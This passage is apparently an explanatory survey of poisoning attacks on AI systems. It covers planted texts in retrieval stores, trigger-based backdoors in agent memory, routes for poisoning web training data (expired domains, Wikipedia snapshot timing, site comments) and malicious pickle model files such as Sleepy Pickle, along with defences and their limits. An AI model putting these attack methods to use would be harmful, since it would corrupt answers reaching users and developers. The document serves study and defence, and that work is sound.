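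Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant of the ten models compared, but all ten were substantially vulnerable. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison doesn't show how models from late 2026 would do.

The number of correct texts in the store mattered more than the choice of model. The benchmark reran the attacks with 5 or 30 correct texts added for each target question. The table also includes CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), whose planted text presents the right answer as out of date and the false one as current.

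| Correct texts added per question | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG, MS MARCO | CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | CorruptRAG, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 81% | 88% | 96% |
| 5 | 11% | 30% | 50% | 66% |
| 30 | 3% | 8% | 20% | 44% |

Adding only 500 texts to a database of 2.7 million, five for each of 100 questions, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%. Nearly half of the passages that reached the model were still planted. In the earlier test on PaLM 2, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with two planted texts out of five. The models differed, but the other passages probably mattered too, since they now mostly gave the right answer instead of being irrelevant.

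A defender could not easily copy this result. The researchers knew which questions the attacker had chosen. They had a model write texts that supported the right answers and, like the attacker, put the question at the front of each text. Ostley doesn't know which of its customers' questions someone will target, and its manual may mention the drain valve only once.

CorruptRAG held up much better against the extra texts. It was designed to need only one planted text per question, but the retrieval scores imply that the benchmark planted five, so the table doesn't measure the single-text version. CorruptRAG and the benchmark share several authors. More recent attacks follow the same approach. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes one whose planted text explains why the answer supposedly changed and cites seemingly independent authorities.

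### Poisoning an agent's memory

Some agents keep a memory of past tasks and look up similar ones before they act. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, planted false records in such memories and made the agent retrieve them only when the user's request contained a trigger. This gives the attacker something close to a backdoor without altering the model, because the search responds to the trigger as trained weights would in an ordinary backdoor.

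The researchers looked for a trigger $t$ that moves any request containing it to a separate region of the vector space. In simplified form, they minimised

$$-\,\text{average}\,\|E(q+t)-c_n\|\;+\;\lambda\cdot\text{average}\,\|E(q+t)-\bar{E}(t)\|.$$

Here $c_n$ are the centres of the clusters of ordinary requests, and $\bar{E}(t)$ is the average vector of requests with the trigger. The first term pushes the vectors of triggered requests away from those of ordinary ones, and the second pulls them closer to each other. Planted records that contain the trigger have vectors in the same region, so the system retrieves them for triggered requests but not for ordinary ones.

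Chen and colleagues tested an agent that plans driving manoeuvres, one that answers questions and one that works with health records. They planted 20 poisoned records among 23,000 for the driving agent, 4 among 10,000 for the question-answering agent and 2 among 700 for the health agent. The abstract gives the share of poisoned records as under 0.1%, but for the health agent it was 0.29%. That agent normally starts with only four records, and the researchers enlarged its memory because almost any attack worked on one that small.

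The abstract also reports an average attack success rate above 80%. That figure, more precisely 81.2%, is the share of triggered requests for which every retrieved record was poisoned. The intended final effect, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

Even the 62.6% probably includes some ordinary mistakes. In one test with a competing method's trigger, all the records the search returned were poisoned in just 1.2% of cases, but the final effect still occurred in 45.1%. The question-answering agent in that test got only 51% of questions right without any attack. The main comparison gives no rate of final effects for an unpoisoned agent, so ordinary mistakes can't be subtracted.

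The attack is also demanding to carry out, because the attacker must be able to write to the memory and get the trigger into a user's request. The researchers also let the attacker inspect the encoder, although triggers designed for one encoder often worked on others.

Whether a poisoning attack works can depend on how the search measures similarity. Zhang and colleagues tested Phantom, an attack that makes a system refuse any question containing a chosen word. On Natural Questions, it never succeeded with cosine similarity but succeeded 97% of the time with the dot product. The dot product does not divide by the vectors' lengths, so an attacker can raise a text's score just by giving it a longer vector. A success rate measured on one search program may therefore not hold for another.

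### Defences

The simplest defences are rewording the question before the search and filtering out odd text by its perplexity. In the original tests on Natural Questions, rewording lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 87%. Filtering did little because a language model had written the false passages, so they read like normal prose. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped more, but the attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

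Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on the Natural Questions dataset with GPT-4o-mini. With no attack and no defence, the system answered 82% of the target questions correctly.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG success | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 27% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 27% |
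| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 68% |

InstructRAG prompts the model to explain how the passages support its answer, and AstuteRAG prompts it to combine them with what it learned in training. Both were much better against attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer, cutting the success rate of one such attack from 87% to 1% or less.

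RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits the influence of a single false passage. Chen and colleagues argue that this cannot stop their attack, because they can make every retrieved passage a poisoned one. An attack that planted instructions to refuse still worked 53% of the time against RobustRAG.

TrustRAG first groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes suspicious groups, assuming that planted texts resemble one another. The model then answers from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. This was the most effective defence in the comparison, but it often removed every passage, even when all of them were clean. The model can still answer many trivia questions without any passages, but Ostley's chatbot could not give the price of a spare part, which is recorded only in the store. The loss of accuracy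 would therefore probably be worse for a company than in the benchmark.

#### Whether the tests flatter the defences

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) argue that many filters score well because the poison in their tests is easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. At least eight of 21 published evaluations of defences used poison built this way. A high detection rate means little without knowing how many clean documents the filter removed in normal operation, and twelve of the evaluations did not report this.

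They deleted the question from each of the original planted texts, and the search still returned 93% of them. RAGuard, a filter they rebuilt from its description, missed 19% of the poisoned texts before the deletion and 76% after it. In another test, they lengthened poisoned medical texts to match the clean ones, and TrustRAG's grouping stage then missed 83% of them, up from none. That stage also removed 24% of clean documents across their four collections. A filter that checks whether passages contradict one another removed 42%.

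The two researchers rebuilt some of these filters themselves, and they caution that their method for predicting which tests are too easy was wrong about the direction in 40 of 90 cases. But deleting the question is a simple, well-controlled change, so the result is good evidence that RAGuard's filter depended heavily on something an attacker can leave out. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes the more general point that a defence that reads only the text relies entirely on something the attacker controls.

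The same concern applies to newer defences such as the one in *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), which combines grouping, a search for the typical structure of planted texts, and a consistency check by a language model. It cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO, and raised accuracy under attack from 13–33% to 58–76%. An attacker who knew the encoder still succeeded 27.8% of the time on Natural Questions. Munir and colleagues consider the attack fragile even when the attacker rewrites the texts. However, Kumar and Sahaym list the paper's main poison set among those that repeat the question, and they found no false-alarm rate in the paper.

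*RAGuard* (2026), a defence unrelated to the rebuilt filter of the same name, has the model answer again with each passage removed in turn to see which one changes the answer. This could identify a single planted text, but if five planted texts agree, removing one may change nothing. The paper also reports that its own poison worked at most 1.1% of the time when the system searched by keywords instead of vectors. It does not test the defence against PoisonedRAG, whose texts contain every keyword in the question and would probably do well in a keyword search.

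#### Controlling who writes and whom to trust

A company can also decide which documents to accept and how far to trust each source. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists systems that record where each document came from and systems that control access to the store's contents. The obvious step for Ostley would be to keep forum posts out of answers about safety. This would block an outsider's false post, however well written, but not a deliberately false manual from an employee or supplier.

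There is much less experimental evidence for these controls than for filters. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed defences and found none that keeps a trust score for each source and defines how feedback updates it. Such a score would depend on knowing who really wrote a document, and an attacker who took over a trusted account would inherit its score.

### Company stores and the open web

Nearly all of these experiments assume the attacker has already placed texts in the store. An agent's memory may be easier to poison than these experiments suggest, because the agent itself writes to it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) studies attackers who can only tamper with a tool's output during one task. The memory system then saves a record of the task, including the poison, and may retrieve it in later tasks. If the poison came from a web page, deleting the page would not remove the record.

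The attacker also has to know roughly what people will ask. Rewording a question weakened PoisonedRAG only a little, but Zhang and colleagues found that several attacks worked less well in longer conversations, where the system rewrites the customer's latest question using earlier messages. Systems that search only when the model is unsure of its answer were also more robust. Since each set of texts targets one question, an attacker would have to plant 5,000 texts to cover 1,000 questions at five texts each, which someone at Ostley might notice.

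Few people can write to Ostley's store, so getting a false text into it may be the hard part, except through the forum. Once there, the text has little competition, because a company may have only one passage on a given valve and the model has no other knowledge that would contradict a false one. On the open web, anyone can publish a page, but a page on a popular question competes with many others, and search engines rank pages by more than their text. A page on a question that hardly anyone has written about has less competition, which makes it closer to a text in Ostley's store.

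None of the success rates above come from a live search engine. The MS MARCO texts came from web pages, but the experiments searched a fixed copy of them by vector similarity. Zhang and colleagues left out an attack on systems that cite web pages because their benchmark covers only fixed collections. A planted web page would first have to appear in the search results, and these experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

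## Measurements of how much real training data an outsider can change

In the experiments with poisoned pretraining data, researchers put the poison directly into the training set. A real attacker would have to put it where dataset builders collect text, and it would then have to survive the cleaning before training. Since 2023, researchers have measured both steps on real datasets, mostly without changing anything on the live web.

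### Expired web addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could change by buying expired domains. The datasets are published as lists of web addresses, so whoever buys a listed domain controls the images at its addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same route. People who download the dataset later then get different images from the ones the publisher saw, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. The buyer can't change the captions, because they are part of the list.

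In 2022, researchers looked up every domain on the datasets' lists of image links and checked what the expired ones would cost. For $1,000 they could have taken over at least 0.01% to 0.6% of the images, depending on the dataset (the paper's text gives a slightly higher range than its table). Controlling 0.01% of any one dataset would often have cost no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that share is about 41,000 images. Older lists had a larger share of images on expired domains, with 6.5% in a 2010 dataset against 0.3% in one from 2022. New lists could also be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

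A changed image matters only if people still download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each list, returned an error for every image request, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months. They also trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images for each target picture, or 0.00025% of the data. The model gave the target picture the attacker's label in six of ten cases. In another test, a safety filter wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures.

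The researchers found no sign that anyone had already done this. In one dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its images, and the new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 4 million domains hosted at least one changed image, but they could inspect only a few thousand of them.

After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes of the images, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional for this reason. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

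Buying a domain is a less important route for poisoning language models, because their developers often start from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the pages themselves. The purchase doesn't change copies already in the archive, so the attacker has to change the page before the crawler visits.

### Wikipedia edits before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and offers regular snapshots instead. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit present when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so they could predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy most articles.

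The researchers made no edits. From 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, they found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Using this and the errors in their predictions, they estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They consider the estimate conservative in some respects, but it ignores bans on offending addresses and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would probably stop anyone from reaching that share. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

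To make the timing unpredictable, they suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, this would protect

$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 90\%$$

of articles. Another option was to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the reversions made in that time. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

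Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training text than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of The Pile, a public training dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer public dataset. They therefore studied ordinary websites, where planted text has to get through much heavier cleaning.

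### What happens between the crawl and the training set

Much of the raw web is menus, advertisements and junk. A typical cleaning program extracts the main text of each page, discards pages in unwanted languages, and applies simple rules about length, symbols and repetition. These rules can remove most of the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports tests in which a single filter left only 28.2% of it.

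Deduplication removes documents that are nearly the same. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes the making of a Portuguese model, uses the common method MinHash. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences and estimates the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ from small fingerprints:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If the overlap is high enough, the program keeps only one of the documents. This would stop an attacker who published the same page a thousand times, but not one who posted the same comment on a thousand different pages. Two unrelated pages of 1,000 words that share a 37-word comment overlap by only about 2%. Tucano 2's developers also compared Common Crawl pages only with others from the same snapshot, so a page that the crawler collected in two snapshots could appear twice.

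Quality scoring is the least predictable step. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, describe how a large language model rates sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller classifier then learns to imitate the ratings, because running the large model on every page would cost too much. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. The scores therefore partly measure style, and the method does not check whether a page is true.

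A quality filter can increase the share of unwanted text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that other filters had marked as harmful, so harmful sentences made up a larger share of what was left. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a similar effect for test questions that had leaked onto the web. One widely used classifier ranked all of them in the top 5% of documents. If a developer keeps only the top 5%, the questions become $1/0.05=20$ times as common in the training set. Poison that resembled the high-ranked text would become more common in the same way.

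Filters stop crude poison, such as the incoherent text used by Bouaziz and colleagues, but they have much less to detect in false statements written in ordinary prose, like those used by Hu and colleagues.

Developers may also come to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that once models were large enough, they performed better when trained on unfiltered text than on filtered text. No attacker had planted the low-quality text in those tests, so the result is not evidence that larger models also tolerate poison.

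### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues considered an attacker who posts comments automatically on many websites, as propagandists do on social media. Ostley's customer forum would be one possible target. They estimated the chance that a comment intended for a random page in Common Crawl would end up in a training set:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{text extracted})\times P(\text{page passes filters}).$$

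They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on stored copies and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, about 37 words in total. The program that extracts the main text kept 71.9% of these. The researchers then applied the cleaning steps of Dolma 3. The simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left after that, so 5.5% passed all three. Overall,

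$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013=0.13\%.$$

Deduplication made no difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but survival did not significantly improve. Both results make sense if the filters respond mainly to the page around the comment, so that a planted comment gets through when it is on a good page.

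The estimate is probably too high for an attacker who posts without accounts. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, even those where a stranger can't add one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (23%) had a form that accepted comments from people without an account. Counting only those would reduce the 0.13% to about 0.03%. Replacing a published comment also avoids the site's spam filter and moderators, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that such protections could make the real figure lower.

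They calculate that placing 250 poisoned documents, the number that produced a gibberish backdoor in earlier experiments, would take attempts on 100,000 to 1 million pages. At a success rate of 0.13%, it would take about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,500 would have comments. But 250 comments of roughly 50 tokens each would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the 420,000 that worked in the earlier experiments. An attacker might therefore need many more comments, even for a gibberish backdoor.

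Automated advertising also lets strangers put content on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read.

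Developers could remove comments before training or treat pages with open comment forms as less trustworthy. Removing all comments would prevent poisoning through them but also discard useful discussions.

### Text planted by opponents of AI

Some people already try to get bad text into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, unrelated to the two Zhang-led groups in earlier sections) identified 3,312 actions against AI that people had discussed or reported in Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over it. Only 4.6% of these involved data poisoning. The researchers then tracked the output of three tools. Two were tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by leading it through an endless series of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers text and code with deliberate errors.

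Common Crawl contained 564 different documents from three websites running such tools. One tarpit page, collected in early 2025, was also in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl. This is direct evidence that such text can reach a real training set without researchers placing it there. A tarpit's main purpose is to waste a crawler's resources, so the page may not have been an attempt at poisoning, and a single page is very unlikely to have affected a model. The researchers only looked for websites that people had revealed on Reddit, so there may be more pages like it.

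They also ran samples from the tools through public cleaning programs. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed in its original form, but 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain samples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cleaning programs select documents by format and do not check whether the content is correct.

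### What planted text did to models

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments could affect a model by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text from Dolma 3. They added statements to the text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added.

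| Model size | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Even the smallest dose clearly affected the largest model before fine-tuning, but little of the effect remained afterward. The researchers used only 20 test items for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of two or three points could be chance. When they wrote the poison as plain text, without labels such as "User" or "Q" that would make it easier to filter, the largest model ended 0.3 points below the clean one at the highest dose. Graf and colleagues have good evidence that planted comments can change a pretrained model, but not that the comments would noticeably change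 the finished chatbot.

Comments would also be unlikely to supply the highest dose. If 0.13% of the pages in a training set had a 50-token comment and each page had 1,000 tokens, the comments would make up about 0.0065% of the text, which is between the lowest dose and the middle dose, 0.01%.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In another test, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph. Only 1.2% of the planted gibberish survived, and the trigger for harmful answers survived in 6.7% of pages, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore seems much better at removing triggers than at removing false claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

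#### Medical misinformation

False claims could do more harm in medicine. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested this with The Pile, which includes medical papers from the PubMed database. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation written by a language model. This was 0.001% of the text, the same as the smallest dose in the comment experiments.

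Futurism and the clinical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* both put the resulting increase in harmful output at 4.8%, but neither says whether that is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model gave 10 harmful answers in 100, the poisoned model would give about 10.5 in the first case and nearly 15 in the second.

The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, TechSpot reports, and fine-tuning on instructions did not repair them. In the experiments with company preferences, similar fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they are a reason not to assume that fine-tuning will remove false information a model has learned.

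Alber and colleagues had more success checking the answers. Their program finds medical terms in a model's answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share $R$ of harmful content that it catches with the share $P$ of its warnings that are correct, was 85.7%:

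$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

These two figures imply that $P$ was about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. The check does not remove the poison from the model. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, describes the check as still in development. It also needs a reliable database of the subject, and many other subjects, including Ostley's boilers, have no comparable database.

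### Private training data

Researchers could make these measurements because the datasets are public. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3 and all of FineWeb, and the developers of both published their cleaning programs. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements for a commercial model without knowing which sites its developer crawls, what text it buys, and how it filters and rewrites the result. Graf and colleagues caution that large companies may crawl and filter differently from the public projects.

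Small differences in cleaning could greatly change the estimates. If a company's filters kept 20% of pages with comments, rather than 5.5%, the estimated chance of inclusion would rise from 0.13% to about 0.5%. If its extraction program discarded comments, the chance would be close to zero. A company may also train several times on sources it trusts, so a poisoned Wikipedia article could have more influence than Wikipedia's small share of documents suggests.

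Zhang and colleagues cite findings that over 28% of the most important and best-maintained sources in one public dataset became fully closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. If good sites close while poorly maintained or malicious ones stay open, the poisoned share of the remaining data could grow even if nobody adds new poison. A company that pays for access to the closed sites would be less affected, but a public crawl would not reveal such agreements.

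Secrecy also makes an attacker's work harder, because someone who targets a commercial model has to guess how its training data is filtered. An attacker can test poison against an open model's published filters, although this brought Graf and colleagues no significant improvement. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from searching the training data for planted pages, as Zhang and colleagues did with FineWeb. Researchers who find a suspicious page in Common Crawl can't tell whether a particular company trained on it.

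## How loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code

Pickle is a Python file format, and loading a pickle file can run code. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use this format.

### Why developers saved models as pickles

While a program trains a model, it keeps the model in memory as a Python object, which contains the weights, their names and often other settings. To save the model, the program has to turn this object into a string of bytes, and another program has to rebuild the object from those bytes to use the model later. Pickle comes with Python, does each job in one line of code and works for almost any Python object. JSON, a common text format, can by default store only some of Python's built-in types, according to Python's *pickle* documentation. The security company Trail of Bits says in *Never a dill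 moment* (2021) that pickling also saves memory and lets developers pause and resume training.

Pickle is also the default format for weights in PyTorch, the main library for developing models, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. A PyTorch file is usually an archive that holds the numbers and a pickle with instructions for assembling them. A file called `pytorch_model.bin` can therefore contain a pickle, even though the word isn't in its name.

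### A list of instructions

A pickle is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. The interpreter runs them in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that put a number on the stack or combine several items into a list. The format has no instructions for loops, conditions or arithmetic, but a pickle can make the interpreter call Python functions on the user's computer, including functions that run whole programs.

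The table traces a pickle that prints one word. The pickle has the same structure as an example in Python's documentation, but calls the print function instead of running an operating system command.

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the name `print` | Finds the print function and adds it | print |
| MARK | Marks where the arguments will start | print, mark |
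| STRING, with the text "hello" | Adds the text | print, mark, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Bundles everything above the mark | print, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Removes the function and the bundle, calls the function and adds its result | None |
| STOP | Returns the top item and ends | empty |

The print function returns "None", Python's value for "no result". The word passed to print appears on the screen at REDUCE, while the file is still loading, so the user doesn't have to run the model. If the pickle instead named a function that runs system commands and supplied a command as the text, the interpreter would execute it in the same way. GLOBAL can be dangerous even without REDUCE, because it imports a Python module, and importing a module runs its code.

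The pickle contains only the function's name, not its code, so it can call only functions that already exist on the user's computer. This hardly restricts an attacker, because Python has built-in functions that run text as code, and the attacker can store a whole program in the pickle as text.

After the call, a malicious model file would go on to build the model. STOP returns only the top item, now the model, and the leftover "None" underneath is discarded. Hugging Face demonstrates this by adding a print instruction to a pickled sentence. Loading the file prints the extra message and then returns the original sentence. A model that loads and works normally is therefore no evidence that its file is safe.

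### A feature that Python's developers warned about

Pickle calls functions because some objects can't be rebuilt from stored data alone. Kellas and colleagues give the example of an object whose weights are in a separate file. Its developer can specify a function that reads the file, and pickle records the function's name and the filename. When someone loads the pickle, the interpreter calls that function to get the weights, and it would call a harmful function the same way.

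Python's developers knew about this danger long before anyone shared language models. *3.14.6 Security*, a page in the Python 2.2 documentation, advised against unpickling text from a dubious source. It also called one of Python's own modules a "huge security hole" because the module unpickled cookies, which web servers receive from strangers.

Python 2.2 had a safety check that refused to call certain functions unless someone had marked them as safe. In *PEP 307*, van Rossum and Peters (2003) announced that the check was being removed because it gave "a false sense of security". Nobody had done the long audit needed to show that it worked, and bugs made it easy to get around. Python's developers added in a note on the change that no use of pickle justified the effort of such an audit. This judgment was reasonable when people mostly loaded pickles they had made, but it became a problem when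 they began downloading models from strangers.

Trail of Bits reported its concerns about shared models to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. The maintainers replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking whether a model was trustworthy.

### Sleepy Pickle

In June 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* described Sleepy Pickle, a technique that connects the two meanings of "backdoor". The code in the pickle file changes the model as it loads, rather than attacking the computer, to harm people who use the model later.

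The researchers first tried this on GPT-2-XL, an older language model. They used a modified version of ROME, the editing method behind PoisonGPT, to calculate a small change to the weights that would make the model claim drinking bleach cures the flu. They then added code to the model's pickle file to apply this change during loading, which increased the file's size by less than 0.1%. The code first checked the computer's time zone, so an attacker could limit the damage to one region.

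In two other demonstrations, the injected code replaced part of the program that runs the model and left the weights unchanged. One recorded users' private data and revealed it when a document contained a secret word. The other added malicious links to the model's summaries of web pages.

None of the three is strictly a model backdoor. The claim about bleach needs no trigger in the user's question, so it is targeted poisoning that depends on the computer's location. The data theft has a trigger, but ordinary code responds to it, rather than anything the model has learned. The technique could also plant a real model backdoor, because the code can make any change to the weights that an attacker has calculated in advance.

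An attacker might prefer making the model give false answers to stealing files, because a company can run the model on an isolated computer with a strict firewall. Code that tries to send files to the attacker may then fail, but false answers still reach users through the application's normal output.

The change to the model is also harder to find than in PoisonGPT, where anyone could have compared the published weights with the originals. In the GPT-2-XL demonstration, the exploit changes the weights only in memory and leaves the stored weights intact. Trail of Bits claims that the exploit leaves no trace on disk, which is true of the changed weights but overstated in general, because the pickle itself may be saved as a file. A scanner can then examine that file, and its fingerprint will differ from the original's.

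Sleepy Pickle was a demonstration by researchers, not an attack they had discovered. They report no success rates and give no test results to support their statement that GPT-2-XL kept its other knowledge.

### Safetensors

The most direct solution is a file format that can't contain instructions. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights, along with labels such as the name and dimensions of each block of numbers. It can't name a function to call, so loading it doesn't run code from the file. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits supported the format's design.

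The format stores less than a pickle, which can describe the entire object. A program loading a file in this format must already know how the model's layers fit together. This is a minor inconvenience for common language models, because standard libraries already contain their designs, but models with unusual components are harder to convert. Even after converting a model, developers often leave the old pickle in the same repository (the folder on the hub that holds a model's files), where people can still download it.

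### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues measured the formats of popular models on Hugging Face ten times over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of the repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle, and 21% contained no other format. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an increase in monthly downloads of repositories with pickles, from 500 million to 2.1 billion.

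That growth exaggerates the risk. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion monthly downloads were of repositories that also had a safetensors copy, and some users presumably loaded only that copy. The survey also grew from 2,296 repositories to 16,661. The roughly 400 million monthly downloads of repositories without a safetensors copy better indicate how many people still depend on pickle.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey, which found pickles in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%. It covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The earlier survey included older repositories, so the two results don't show that use of pickle fell from 45% to 9% in a year. The lower share does suggest that developers of new models now mostly choose other formats.

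Kellas and colleagues identified pickles by file extension. In the newer survey, Qin and colleagues started with 10,125 files whose extensions suggested a pickle and excluded 580 that turned out not to need a pickle. This correction is too small to explain the difference between the two surveys.

Pickles also remain common among widely used models. The most popular pickle model in the newer survey came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads, and NVIDIA and IBM had published others. Neither percentage is specific to language models, since the hub also hosts models for images, speech and other tasks.

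### PyTorch's restricted loading

Users who need to load a pickle can use an interpreter that refuses to call most functions. PyTorch added such a loader in version 1.13 as the `weights_only` setting. According to PyTorch's documentation, the loader allows only the functions and classes needed to rebuild weights and some basic data types, and it can't import anything else while loading. The pickle in the table above would fail at `GLOBAL` because `print` is not an allowed function.

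At first, users had to turn this setting on themselves. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that it would become the default from version 2.6. The announcement called the old default "inherently unsafe" and mentioned a recent attack on large computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance. The change stopped some existing programs from working, which helps explain why it took so long.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular model repositories that offered only pickles and found that the restricted loader would reject at least one file in 219 of them (15.4%). These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the blocked functions came from well-known libraries and had legitimate uses.

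Some libraries deal with this by turning the restriction off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so when it loads its own models. Hugging Face's scanner marked one of these models, with over a million downloads, as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to review the model and the library's source code by hand to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do.

Their own loader, PickleBall, analyses each library's source code to make a separate list of permitted functions for that library. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Most of the harmless models it rejected belonged to YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Qin and colleagues explain that such models use unusual functions, some of which an attacker could misuse.

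#### Flaws in the restricted loader

A restricted loader is safe only if its own code has no serious flaws. In April 2025, the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) entry reported that a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only` turned on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, which affected versions up to 2.5.1, so anyone who had upgraded to get the safer default was already protected. Users who had followed PyTorch's advice and turned the setting on in an older version were still at risk.

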